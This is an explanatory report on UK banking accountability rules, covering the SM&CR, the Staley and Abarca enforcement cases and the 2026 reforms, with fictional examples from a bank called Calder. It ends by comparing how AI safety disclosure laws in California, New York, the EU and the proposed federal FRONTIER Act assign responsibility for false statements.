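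The Treasury was by then planning to extend the regime to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them small, and considered a reversed burden of proof disproportionate for them. Opponents of the presumption also thought it unfair to end a manager's career because they couldn't prove that a conversation had taken place, and expected human rights challenges. They worried that managers would spend their time compiling records to defend themselves, and that good candidates would turn the jobs down. In 2025, after the presumption was dropped, several firms told the Treasury that the UK's accountability rules still deter international candidates, particularly Americans.

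Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. He was mostly right about cases with good records, because regulators can demand documents and compel people to answer questions. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is thin. Suppose the reporting head says she rang the treasurer in February to ask about pledged bonds, but he doesn't remember the call and neither made a note. She would probably lose under the presumption, but the regulator might lose under the duty. Regulators may not bring cases they expect to lose, so the change probably weakened the threat to managers more than Bailey suggested.

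### Owning up, and the crime of misleading a regulator

In May, the reporting head discovers the £900 million error. Nobody outside the bank has noticed, and the June return is due in a few weeks.

Under the FCA's Principle 11, the bank itself must be open and cooperative with regulators and disclose anything about the firm that they would reasonably expect to be told. The PRA has an equivalent rule. The basic conduct rule on openness applies to nearly all Calder's staff, and for most of them this means answering regulators' questions honestly.

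Under Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4, the reporting head must also disclose what regulators would reasonably expect to know, even if they haven't asked. This clearly includes a £900 million shortfall in the bank's emergency reserves, but not a rounding error. She can normally leave the decision to the compliance department. But if compliance waits three weeks for a lawyer's opinion, she would be wise to ring the supervisor herself.

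A bank must also disclose when a senior manager breaks a conduct rule. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) describes such breaches as serious enough that firms already have to report them under Principle 11. The FCA now requires firms to report breaches by unapproved stand-ins as soon as practicable, rather than in an annual return.

None of this is criminal unless someone required to give a regulator information knowingly or recklessly provides information that is false or misleading in a material way, which is an offence under section 398 of the Financial Services and Markets Act. The March return probably wasn't a crime because she believed it, but sending the same bond figure in June would be. When the bank commits the offence, an officer is also guilty if she consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect.

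The maximum penalty under section 398 is an unlimited fine, even for a deliberate lie. However, lying to investigators during a formal investigation carries up to two years in prison, and prosecutors could charge a lie told for gain as fraud. Section 398 covers more conduct than section 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley because it includes recklessness, but its maximum penalty is lighter.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

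In 2013 Parliament created a different offence, for which senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms can go to prison for up to seven years. It took effect in March 2016. The offence concerns running a bank badly and does not require a false statement.

Suppose Calder's chief executive pushes through a plan to double its property lending, although the risk chief has warned him in writing that a 20% fall in prices could make the bank fail. Prices fall by 25% and the bank collapses. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors would have to prove that he took or agreed to the decision, or failed to take steps to prevent it, and that he knew at the time that it might cause the bank to fail. They would also have to prove that his conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of someone in his position, and that the decision caused the failure.

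Causation may be the hardest of these to prove. Banks usually fail for several reasons at once, and a defence lawyer could point to the wider crash, a run by depositors or a loan book the manager inherited. The offence also has little to do with reporting. A false return might hide a reckless decision from supervisors, but returns seldom determine how managers run the business.

### Attestations

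After the bond error, Calder's supervisors want to know that the bank has fixed the cause. They have thousands of firms to watch, so instead of sending in a team to check, they might ask the reporting head to sign an attestation by 30 September.

The signer is normally the senior person responsible for the problem, sometimes the chief executive, and the statement concerns a specific task or risk. In 2014 the FCA described four types of statement. In the lightest, the signer promises to tell the FCA if a risk gets worse. In the second, the signer promises to do something by a certain date. In the third, the signer confirms that the firm has fixed a problem. The fourth also requires somebody, such as the internal auditors, to verify the work.

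The FCA set these out in a letter to its Practitioner Panel, an official body that represents regulated firms, after firms complained that supervisors had no clear criteria for requesting attestations and requested too many. Signers worried about having to vouch, often at short notice, for work that other people had done, and suspected that the FCA was collecting evidence to use against them later. Some also thought that supervisors were handing their own job to the people they supervised. The FCA kept using attestations but promised to be clearer about what it wanted and to oversee requests more closely.

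Some of these complaints were fair. Nobody could check a statement that "all liquidity returns are accurate", so the reporting head shouldn't have to sign one. She could sign a narrower statement that her team has removed pledged bonds from the total, and that internal auditors tested the last three returns and found no other pledged bonds, because she can verify each part first. The suspicion about evidence was also correct, since a signed statement makes it easier to prove that she misled the regulator. But this is a weak objection, because that risk gives her a good reason to check the statement before she signs.

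### Company accounts and the board's declaration

Britain considered a system much closer to the American one for published accounts. Under its existing disclosure rules, the people responsible at a listed company must state, by name, that to the best of their knowledge the accounts give a true and fair view. The whole board approves the accounts, and directors commit an offence punishable by a fine if they approve accounts that they know are defective, or are reckless about whether they are. But nobody had to state publicly that the company's internal controls worked.

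The collapse of the construction company Carillion in 2018 led to several official reviews. Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange, led one and recommended in 2019 that chief executives and finance chiefs attest to their boards each year that controls over financial reporting were effective. In 2021 the government consulted on legally requiring a directors' statement about controls, with or without an auditor's opinion on it. Companies pointed to the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley for American companies, and in 2022 the government decided not to legislate. Instead, it asked the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors and writes the UK Corporate Governance Code, to address controls in the Code.

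The result is Provision 29 of the 2024 Code, under which the board should declare in the annual report whether the company's material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. The board should also describe any controls that were not effective and what it is doing about them. The provision applies to financial years beginning in 2026 or later, so most companies will make their first declarations in 2027.

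The declaration covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones, so it is broader than the American section 404 report. In other respects it is much weaker. Auditors don't have to give an opinion on it, no individual signs it, and a company can depart from the Code if it explains why. A director accused of approving a false declaration could answer that the whole board had agreed to it. The SM&CR removed much of this *Murder on the Orient Express* defence for bankers, but the Code leaves it available to other directors.

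### The 2026 reform

The government and both regulators want to halve the SM&CR's burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. They are doing it in two phases because much of the regime's detail is in an Act of Parliament, which the regulators can't change themselves.

Most of the first phase took effect on 24 April 2026, and some changes followed on 10 July. Criminal record checks are now valid for six months instead of three, and firms can skip them for senior managers who move within the same group. In July the FCA also raised several size thresholds by about 30%, so fewer firms have to meet its "enhanced" standards.

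The second phase is only a proposal, which the regulators published in October. The main differences for a bank such as Calder would be as follows.

| | Before April 2026 | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary cover | Approval within 12 weeks | Application within 12 weeks | Application within 18 weeks |
| New senior managers | Regulator approves all | Regulator approves all | Regulator approves the top roles; firms vet the rest and notify it |
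| Deadline for the regulator's decision | Three months | Three months | Two months |
| Changes to statements of responsibilities | Sent to regulators as they occur | Latest version sent within six months | Kept up to date and sent on request |
| Staff certificates | Every year, sometimes several per person | Every year, with fewer duplicates | None |
| Duty of responsibility | Applies | Applies | Applies |

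The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year complying with the regime and that the proposals would cut this by about 53%, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The largest saving, £133 million, would come from ending staff certificates.

There is less evidence about what the paperwork achieved. HM Treasury concluded that several of the legal requirements don't improve governance or conduct, but most of the 58 responses to its consultation came from financial firms and their trade bodies, which bear the costs. Their experience is useful, but they would be unlikely to notice a scandal that the paperwork had prevented. According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms*, the regulators recognise that a lighter burden may bring more risk.

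Replacing approval with notification for some roles is the most debatable change. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026). Chief executives, finance chiefs, risk chiefs and chairs would still need approval. The head of internal audit and the chair of the audit committee would not, although they are among the people best placed to catch a false return. A minority of respondents told HM Treasury that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company. In response, the government plans to let regulators require approval at particular firms. Notified managers would have the same duties as approved ones.

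HM Treasury also wants to remove the detailed requirements on statements of responsibilities, conduct training and breach reporting from the Act, so that the regulators can decide what to put in their own rulebooks. Some respondents objected that a requirement in the Act stops firms from letting the statements become vague. The regulators would still require the statements, but they could relax the requirement later without asking Parliament.

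All this depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill. The government introduced it in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, and the version the Lords sent to the Commons is dated 15 September, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). After the Commons committee stage, the bill still needs a report stage, a third reading, agreement between the two Houses on any amendments, and Royal Assent. The regulators are taking comments until 22 January 2027 and hope to publish final rules by the end of June, with the changes taking effect about six months later.

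Calder's reporting head would then stop being a senior manager. The FCA plans to abolish SMF18, which the regulators think firms have overused, and her responsibility for the returns would pass to another senior manager, most likely the finance chief. She would still have to be honest with regulators under the basic conduct rules, but would no longer have a senior manager's duty to volunteer bad news or be subject to the duty of responsibility. The FCA also proposes new guidance on how far senior managers can rely on the people they delegate to, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). If Calder filed another false bond figure in 2028, the case could depend on that guidance, because the finance chief would say he had relied on her.

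## What the UK regime has done in practice

In the regime's best-known case, the chairman of Barclays signed a letter to the FCA and relied on his chief executive, Jes Staley, to make sure it was true. The letter was misleading, and the FCA fined and banned Staley, although he had neither written nor signed it.

### How Barclays wrote the letter

Staley joined Barclays in December 2015 after a long career at JPMorgan, where he ran the private bank, whose clients included Jeffrey Epstein. In July 2019 US authorities arrested Epstein for sex trafficking of minors, and newspapers began to write about his ties to Staley. On 15 August Jonathan Davidson, a director at the FCA, spoke by phone to Barclays' chairman, Nigel Higgins, and asked him to explain in writing how Barclays had satisfied itself about the relationship.

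The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) reconstructs what happened next almost hour by hour, because the tribunal reheard the whole case when Staley challenged the FCA's decision. The case was only about the letter, and the FCA never alleged that he took part in Epstein's crimes or knew about them.

Barclays' general counsel, Bob Hoyt, worked from talking points that Staley had just used to explain himself to Bowdoin College in the US, where Staley was a trustee. Hoyt first drafted a full account for Staley to send to Higgins, who would pass it on to the FCA. Staley's lawyers advised replacing it with a shorter letter from Higgins, which meant that the only person who knew the facts would no longer sign the statement about them.

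The wording became less accurate as it became shorter.

| Version | How close the two men were | When they were last in contact |
|---|---|---|
| Talking points, September 2019 | "Professionally fairly close" for seven or eight years, with limited contact after Epstein's 2008 conviction | Not since Staley joined Barclays |
| Draft of 1 October | "Only occasional meetings" since Epstein left prison | "In 2015" |
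| First draft of 5 October | "Did not have a close relationship" | "Before he joined Barclays in 2015" |
| Letter sent on 8 October | "Did not have a close relationship" | "Well before he joined Barclays in 2015" |

The FCA itself prompted the denial of a close relationship. On 4 October Higgins read the draft to Davidson over the phone, and Davidson asked him to say that the two men were not close. Hoyt replaced the sentence about occasional meetings with this statement because he thought both meant the same thing.

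Hoyt then emailed the draft to Staley, asking him to confirm that the language was "fair and accurate". When they spoke the next day, Staley asked about the new wording. Hoyt replied that it seemed right, given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley said it was fine and asked for one change, to the tense of a verb in another paragraph.

The FCA accepted the letter and asked nothing further. A month later JPMorgan told the FCA about some emails, and the FCA compelled the bank to hand over more than 1,200. In 2008, while Epstein was in prison, Staley wrote to him that he missed him and asked for advice on negotiating his pay. In other emails, according to the FCA, he described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends. He also kept Epstein informed about his talks with Barclays in 2015. They last spoke around 29 October, a day after Barclays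 announced his appointment.

### What the tribunal decided

Staley argued that both statements were accurate. He said that he and Epstein had been close only professionally, and that "contact" meant meeting in person, which they had last done in April 2015. The tribunal rejected both points because the letter had denied a close relationship of any kind, and because emails and phone calls are contact in ordinary English. Under cross-examination, Staley accepted that he "misspoke" when he said he and Epstein were not close.

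Staley's state of mind was harder to establish. The FCA alleged recklessness, so the tribunal asked whether he knew the facts that made the statements wrong, whether he was aware that the letter might mislead the FCA, and whether it was unreasonable to take that risk. His lawyer conceded that taking the risk was unreasonable if the FCA could prove that Staley was aware of it.

Staley denied being aware of any risk, so the tribunal had to infer that he was. He knew how close he had been to Epstein. According to the letter, its assurances came from conversations with him, so he could expect the FCA to believe them. He also knew that a full account would probably lead to an investigation and endanger his job. The tribunal concluded that he had approved both statements knowing they were inaccurate.

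Staley knew the sentences were wrong. He was reckless about their effect on the FCA, because he took the risk that somebody would rely on them. The FCA did not have to prove that he had set out to deceive anyone.

Staley's best defence was that he had not chosen the letter's wording. He said he had understood the FCA to be asking only whether he knew about Epstein's crimes, and neither Higgins nor Hoyt had objected to the draft. His lawyer added that a man hoping to exploit a convenient error would hardly have asked Hoyt about it. The tribunal answered that Higgins and Hoyt were comfortable with the letter because of what Staley had told them. This seems right, since colleagues who have heard only one person's version of events can't confirm it.

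The FCA made its own case harder to prove. Its note of the August call recorded no question about whether the relationship was close, and nobody took notes of the October call. Davidson defended the poor note partly by saying that Barclays' reply would provide a record, which the tribunal found "extraordinary". If the FCA had emailed Barclays to ask how close the two men were and when they had last communicated in any form, the parties would have had far less to dispute at the 12-day hearing.

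The tribunal found that Staley had broken the rules on integrity, on openness with regulators and on disclosing what they would reasonably expect to know. It added that it could have found a breach of the last two even if he had acted with integrity, for example if he had failed to take reasonable care when he approved the letter. So a senior manager who carelessly approves a false statement is also at risk.

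Neither American certificate would have covered this letter, because it was not a periodic report. Higgins would have signed a certificate modelled on them, and he believed the letter he signed. The tribunal found him a straightforward witness, and the FCA brought no case against him. The FCA could act against the person who knew the truth because the UK rules apply to what a senior manager does and fails to disclose, regardless of who signs.

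The FCA had set the fine at £1,812,800, based partly on deferred shares that Staley expected to receive. Barclays later cancelled the shares, so the tribunal left them out and arrived at £1,006,642.65. It then added 10% because regulators had already disciplined him once, bringing the fine to £1,107,306.92. Losing the shares may have cost him more than the fine. The two cancelled awards had a maximum value of about £6.6 million, and would have paid him about £2.4 million at the average rate of his earlier awards.

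The tribunal also upheld Staley's ban from senior roles in financial services. He did not seek permission to appeal by the 10 July 2025 deadline, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), and the FCA (2025) issued its final notice later that month, nearly six years after the letter.

### A whistleblower and a computer system

The FCA and PRA had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter, according to Comsure's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban former CEO of Barclays*. Staley had tried to identify the anonymous writer, who had raised concerns about Barclays' hiring. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

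The case of Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, also involved no allegation of dishonesty. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB had outsourced much of the work to an IT company owned by its Spanish parent, Sabadell. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with that company and for its compliance with the outsourcing rules.

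The *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for breaching Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which concerns reasonable steps. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled early. According to City AM's *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*, he did not ensure that TSB got sufficient assurance from the supplier before going ahead with the launch. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but much of that confirmation described work it expected to finish by the launch. Abarca then gave TSB's board an assurance that the PRA thought he should not have given in that way, as Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* explains.

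Abarca may have believed what he told the board, but he made the mistake of passing on another company's confidence without finding out what it was based on. This mistake is much more common than Staley's, and anyone who signs a statement that depends on a supplier could make it. A careful manager would have asked which tests the supplier had finished, who had seen the results and what was still outstanding.

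TSB itself paid £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, or about 600 times as much as Abarca. The gap is mostly because the regulators base an individual's fine on his pay and not on the harm to customers. A fine set this way is unlikely to frighten a well-paid executive by itself, and the damage to his career probably matters more.

### How many investigations lead to a sanction?

On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into people holding senior management functions and 16 into other individuals under the regime, according to a freedom of information response cited by the law firm Macfarlanes. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one to two years. These counts are old and cover only the cases open on a single day, so dividing the number of sanctions by them would not give a success rate. The FCA has since closed many of its older investigations, of all kinds, without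 taking action.

Very few senior managers have been publicly punished for breaking the regime's conduct rules, although it has covered banks for ten years. In 2025 the PRA fined and banned a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank over failures to control the bank's lending. The same year the FCA announced that it had decided to fine Crispin Odey, a hedge fund manager, £1.8 million and ban him for allegedly frustrating his own firm's disciplinary process against him. He challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. By mid-2026 no senior manager had been publicly punished under the duty of responsibility.

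There is no public record of anyone being prosecuted for causing a bank to fail, either. Britain has had few bank failures since the offence took effect in 2016. The most prominent came in March 2023, when the Bank of England sold the UK arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1. Depositors were withdrawing their money because the bank's American parent had collapsed, so it would have been very difficult to blame the failure on a decision by one of its British managers. The offence has hardly been tested, and any deterrent effect depends on bankers taking it seriously despite the lack of known prosecutions.

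### What firms say about the regime

The main official evidence that the regime works is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed firms it supervises and also drew on interviews and the views of its own supervisors. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour.

That figure is limited evidence of the regime's effects. The firms were telling their own supervisor whether its policy had worked. Those who replied were often senior managers or compliance staff, who would have been describing their own behaviour or the results of their work. The survey also had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, so it could not separate the regime's effects from those of the large fines and new pay rules that followed the financial crisis.

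Self-reports are better evidence about things the respondents can see. If Calder's finance chief says she now knows exactly which returns she answers for, she is probably right, and an outsider could confirm it from her statement of responsibilities. If she says her colleagues have become more honest, she is guessing. She also can't count the problems nobody told her about, which are the ones that matter most here.

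The FCA asked more specific questions in its 2019 review of how banks were applying the regime, and the results were less favourable. It found that senior managers generally understood their own accountability, but that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. Such a bank could sincerely report that behaviour had improved while failing to recognise some breaches.

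Respondents to the reviews between 2023 and 2026 mostly supported individual accountability but complained about the administrative burden, especially slow approvals and the annual staff certificates. Their support deserves some weight, because firms that wanted lighter rules had a reason to call the whole regime useless and most did not. But a firm gives up nothing by praising the principle, and doing so may make the regulator more receptive to a request for less paperwork.

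### Evidence from Australia

Australia introduced a similar regime, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, for its largest banks in July 2018 and smaller ones a year later. Banks had to register their senior executives and set out what each was accountable for. The regulator could disqualify executives who failed in their duties, but it could not fine them. A broader version replaced the regime in 2024 and now also covers insurers and pension funds.

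Elizabeth Sheedy and Dominic Canestrari-Soh studied its effects in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023) and reported that executives had become more diligent about managing risk. Their study is more useful than a regulator's survey because they were independent and interested in how executives did their work. But they also relied heavily on what people in the industry told them. And in 2018 a royal commission was publicly questioning Australian bank executives about matters such as charging fees to dead customers, so executives who became more careful that year may have done so because of the commission.

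Because the start was staggered, only the large banks were under the regime for the first year. Comparing them with the smaller banks would not isolate the regime's effect, though, because the large banks were also the main targets of the royal commission, and the smaller ones knew their turn was coming and could prepare for it.

Enforcement in Australia was also sparse. The regulator investigated Westpac, one of the country's four largest banks, over alleged serious failures in its money-laundering controls, and closed the case in 2021 without acting under the regime. So the Australian evidence, if it is right, suggests that executives can become more careful even when the regulator punishes almost nobody, at least in the early years.

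### Has anyone measured accuracy?

No published study appears to measure whether the UK or Australian regime made the information firms give their regulators more accurate. Despite its problems, the American research could use published accounts and restatements, but most bank returns are confidential, and so are letters like the one from Barclays. Outsiders saw that letter only because JPMorgan came forward and Staley contested the case.

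The public record is not encouraging. The PRA fined Citigroup's UK businesses about £44 million in 2019 for failures that led to inaccurate returns. In 2021 it fined Standard Chartered about £47 million over misreported liquidity and a lack of openness, and Metro Bank £5.4 million over its reporting on capital. The same year it wrote to banks' chief executives about unreliable returns, after reviews found that some firms took less care over them than over their published accounts.

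These cases show that putting a named manager in charge of regulatory reporting was not enough to make it reliable. They do not show that returns failed to improve under the regime, because some of the errors began before it did and the cases may reflect closer scrutiny by the PRA, as with American restatements.

The PRA could do a much better study with data it already has. Banks resubmit returns when they discover mistakes, so it could compare the number and size of these corrections before and after 2016. Insurers came fully under the regime only in December 2018, so they could serve as a comparison group for almost three years. The comparison would be imperfect because insurers already had a lighter accountability regime. The PRA would also need to audit a random sample of old returns to account for errors that were never corrected.

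### Why there are so few sanctions

On an optimistic reading, a low number of sanctions is a sign that the regime prevents breaches. Managers who know they are named on their firm's responsibilities map would ask more questions, leaving investigators with less to investigate.

But if that were the main explanation, breaches by the banks themselves should also have become rare, and the fines for bad reporting suggest they have not. The PRA announced no penalty against a senior manager at Citigroup, Standard Chartered or Metro Bank. The FCA did decide to fine Metro's former chief executive and finance chief over a misleading announcement to investors, but it used the listing rules rather than the Senior Managers Regime, and both contested the decision.

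There are other possibilities besides weak enforcement. Some of the managers in charge will have taken reasonable steps. Firms also punish people directly, by dismissing them or cancelling their shares. And some cases are still in progress, which can take a long time. The Staley case, about a single four-paragraph letter, took nearly six years.

Those explanations probably account for some of the gap, but seem unlikely to account for nearly all of it. The cases that succeeded had unusually good evidence. The FCA had Staley's own emails from another bank, and Abarca settled. When a manager contests the case, the records are thin, and several people shared the work, regulators may decide it is quicker and safer to fine the bank, as they did before the regime existed.

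The regulators could help settle the question by publishing, for each bank they fine, whether they investigated the responsible senior manager and, without naming her, why they stopped. If they usually stopped because the manager had taken reasonable steps, the optimistic reading would look much stronger. If they usually stopped because they could not prove what she knew, a signed statement about the return would have given them a starting point.

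## What AI developers must tell regulators, and who answers for it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make AI developers disclose how they handle severe risks. In California, New York and the EU, the company can be fined for giving false information. But none of these three makes an executive certify that the information is accurate, as a US officer does for an annual report, or makes a named manager personally liable for it, as the UK does at a bank.

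### What the enacted laws require

The state laws mainly cover frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and are strictest for those with high revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish and follow a safety framework, the developer's own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if, roughly, one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

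| Law | What the developer must state | What counts as false | Who pays | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith | The company, up to $1 million per violation | Nobody |
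| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a registration statement | Close to California's rule | The company, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Nobody |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request from the European Commission, whether deliberate or negligent | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nobody certifies accuracy, though the company's legal representatives must supply the answers |

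Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315's clauses on false statements and penalties are still worth checking separately, because New York changed California's penalties when it borrowed the design.

Suppose Penhale, a fictional AI developer, publishes a report saying that outside biologists tested its new model and found it gave little help with making weapons. The biologists had actually tested an earlier version. The employee who wrote the report assumed the results still applied and didn't ask.

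In California, Penhale could avoid a penalty if its statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. The employee believed what he wrote, but failing to check which model the biologists had tested was hardly reasonable, so Penhale would probably have to pay. This standard is close to negligence, like the UK's duty of responsibility, and the state doesn't have to prove what any executive knew.

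The penalty would hardly hurt a large developer. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). That is about $1 million every 15 minutes. The maximum EU fine for a company that size would be around $1 billion, but the EU's specific rule on false information covers answers to the Commission's formal requests. If Penhale repeated its mistake in such an answer, carelessness would be enough for a fine.

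The EU also has a weak version of the British approach. Many leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that asks them to define who is responsible for severe risks at each level of the company. An official could use those definitions to find the right person to question, but the Commission can't fine or ban that person.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. That makes sense when most of the expertise is inside the companies. But the state depends on the companies for most of the information it would check, and SB 53 does not require an outside audit. If Penhale's report were wrong, the state would most likely learn of it from an employee, and SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers.

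### The signature California dropped

California had earlier come close to creating an AI version of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early versions required the developer of a very large model to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the law. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have signed the certificate. A developer that wanted an exemption because its model lacked dangerous abilities also had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury.

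Start-up founders and investors attacked the perjury clause. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their software. Wiener answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

He was right about the law. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, and the maximum sentence is four years. An executive who honestly misjudged a model would not have been guilty. But the critics had a better point about the certificate, which would have rested partly on a forecast because a developer could claim the exemption before training the model. Even an innocent executive would have had reason to fear that, after a disaster, prosecutors would search her old emails for signs that she had doubted the forecast.

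In August 2024 the state Assembly removed the bill's criminal penalties but still required a senior officer's signature. Under the final version, the officer would have signed an annual statement of compliance and sent it to the state's Attorney General. The officer would also have had to describe how she verified compliance, including what materials she reviewed and which outside parties she relied on. This requirement was stricter than section 302, which makes an officer certify that she has reviewed a report but not explain how.

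Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. SB 53 replaced the officer's signed statement with the ban on false statements by the company, even though legislators had already dealt with the strongest objection to requiring a signature.

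### The outsiders who would sign under the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill under which outsiders would sign instead. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

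The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, sets three tiers of requirements for frontier AI developers. All of them would publish a report with each new model. Developers count as "large" if, over the past three years, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they follow it. "Very large" developers are those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have a licensed verification organisation assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

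| Document | Who writes it | Who signs | The bill's rule on falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | The developer | Nobody | No knowingly inaccurate statement or false impression, with an exception for good faith; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Annual audit | An outside auditor | The lead auditor, certifying the results | None |
| Assessment, at least every six months | A licensed verifier | Its lead partner, certifying that the report is accurate and omits nothing material | No knowing material misrepresentation or omission; the verifier can lose its licence |
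| Response to the assessment | A very large developer | Nobody, though the verifier signs an opinion that goes with it | No material misrepresentation or omission; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Registration statement | A large developer | Nobody | No false information; $10,000 a day |

The bill does not require any officer of the developer to sign anything. The registration statement names contacts, but the first is responsible only for receiving inquiries. The auditor must assess whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of its framework and given them enough authority. This requirement is the closest the bill comes to the UK regime, but it includes no sanction for senior staff who do the job badly.

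The lead partner's certificate resembles an officer certificate, but she does not run the company she is describing. She would be better placed than the Barclays chairman who relied on Jes Staley, because the developer must give her unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. She must also describe any limits on that access. Even so, if a Penhale researcher who signs nothing deletes an alarming test result before she arrives, she may sign a false report in good faith.

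The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Most firms might refuse the work without some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But because the bill rules out most lawsuits, the certificate's value depends heavily on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

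Penhale would not have broken the rule against knowingly making false statements, because nobody there knew that the biologists had tested the wrong version. The bill copies California's good-faith exception, but the exception adds little to this rule, because a statement that somebody knows to be wrong is seldom made in good faith. In California the exception is the company's main defence, since a company can violate SB 53 without knowing that its statement is false.

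The bill also does not specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose a junior engineer at Penhale knew about the earlier version, but the author of the report did not. American judges are generally reluctant to combine different employees' knowledge to find that a company intended to deceive. An officer's signature would make this easier to settle, because investigators could start with what she knew.

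A stricter rule applies to the response to an assessment. It covers any material misrepresentation or omission, with no stated requirement of knowledge. If Penhale wrongly told the government that it had fixed a weakness, an honest mistake would not be a complete defence.

It is unclear how the daily penalty applies to a false report that stays on Penhale's website for 90 days. If the violation continues for as long as people can read the report, Penhale could owe $90 million. Its lawyers would argue that Penhale made the statement once, on the day it published the report, and owes at most $1 million.

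No rule specifically prohibits false statements in the incident reports or in the summaries of risk from internal use, which large developers would send to the Commerce Department about every three months. A deliberate lie in either would probably still be a crime under section 1001 of Title 18, the general federal law on false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. That law applies to individuals whether or not they sign, but prosecutors have to identify who lied and prove that the person did so knowingly and wilfully.

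The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about disclosing catastrophic risk. This would probably displace California's broader ban on false statements, which applies wherever a developer makes them, and leave a narrower ban that covers only knowingly false statements.

The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. OpenAI endorsed parts of it, including the independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, so California's rule might survive. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure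 and audit rules for AI systems that help build new ones. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has privately sent members of Congress a draft bill. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer and report any imminent severe risk within 72 hours. The summary doesn't mention an officer's signature or a rule on false statements, but it is short and the draft is not public, so the bill may contain either.

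President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

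All three have counterparts in the Sarbanes-Oxley system, but the accord has no equivalent of the officer certificate. It is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

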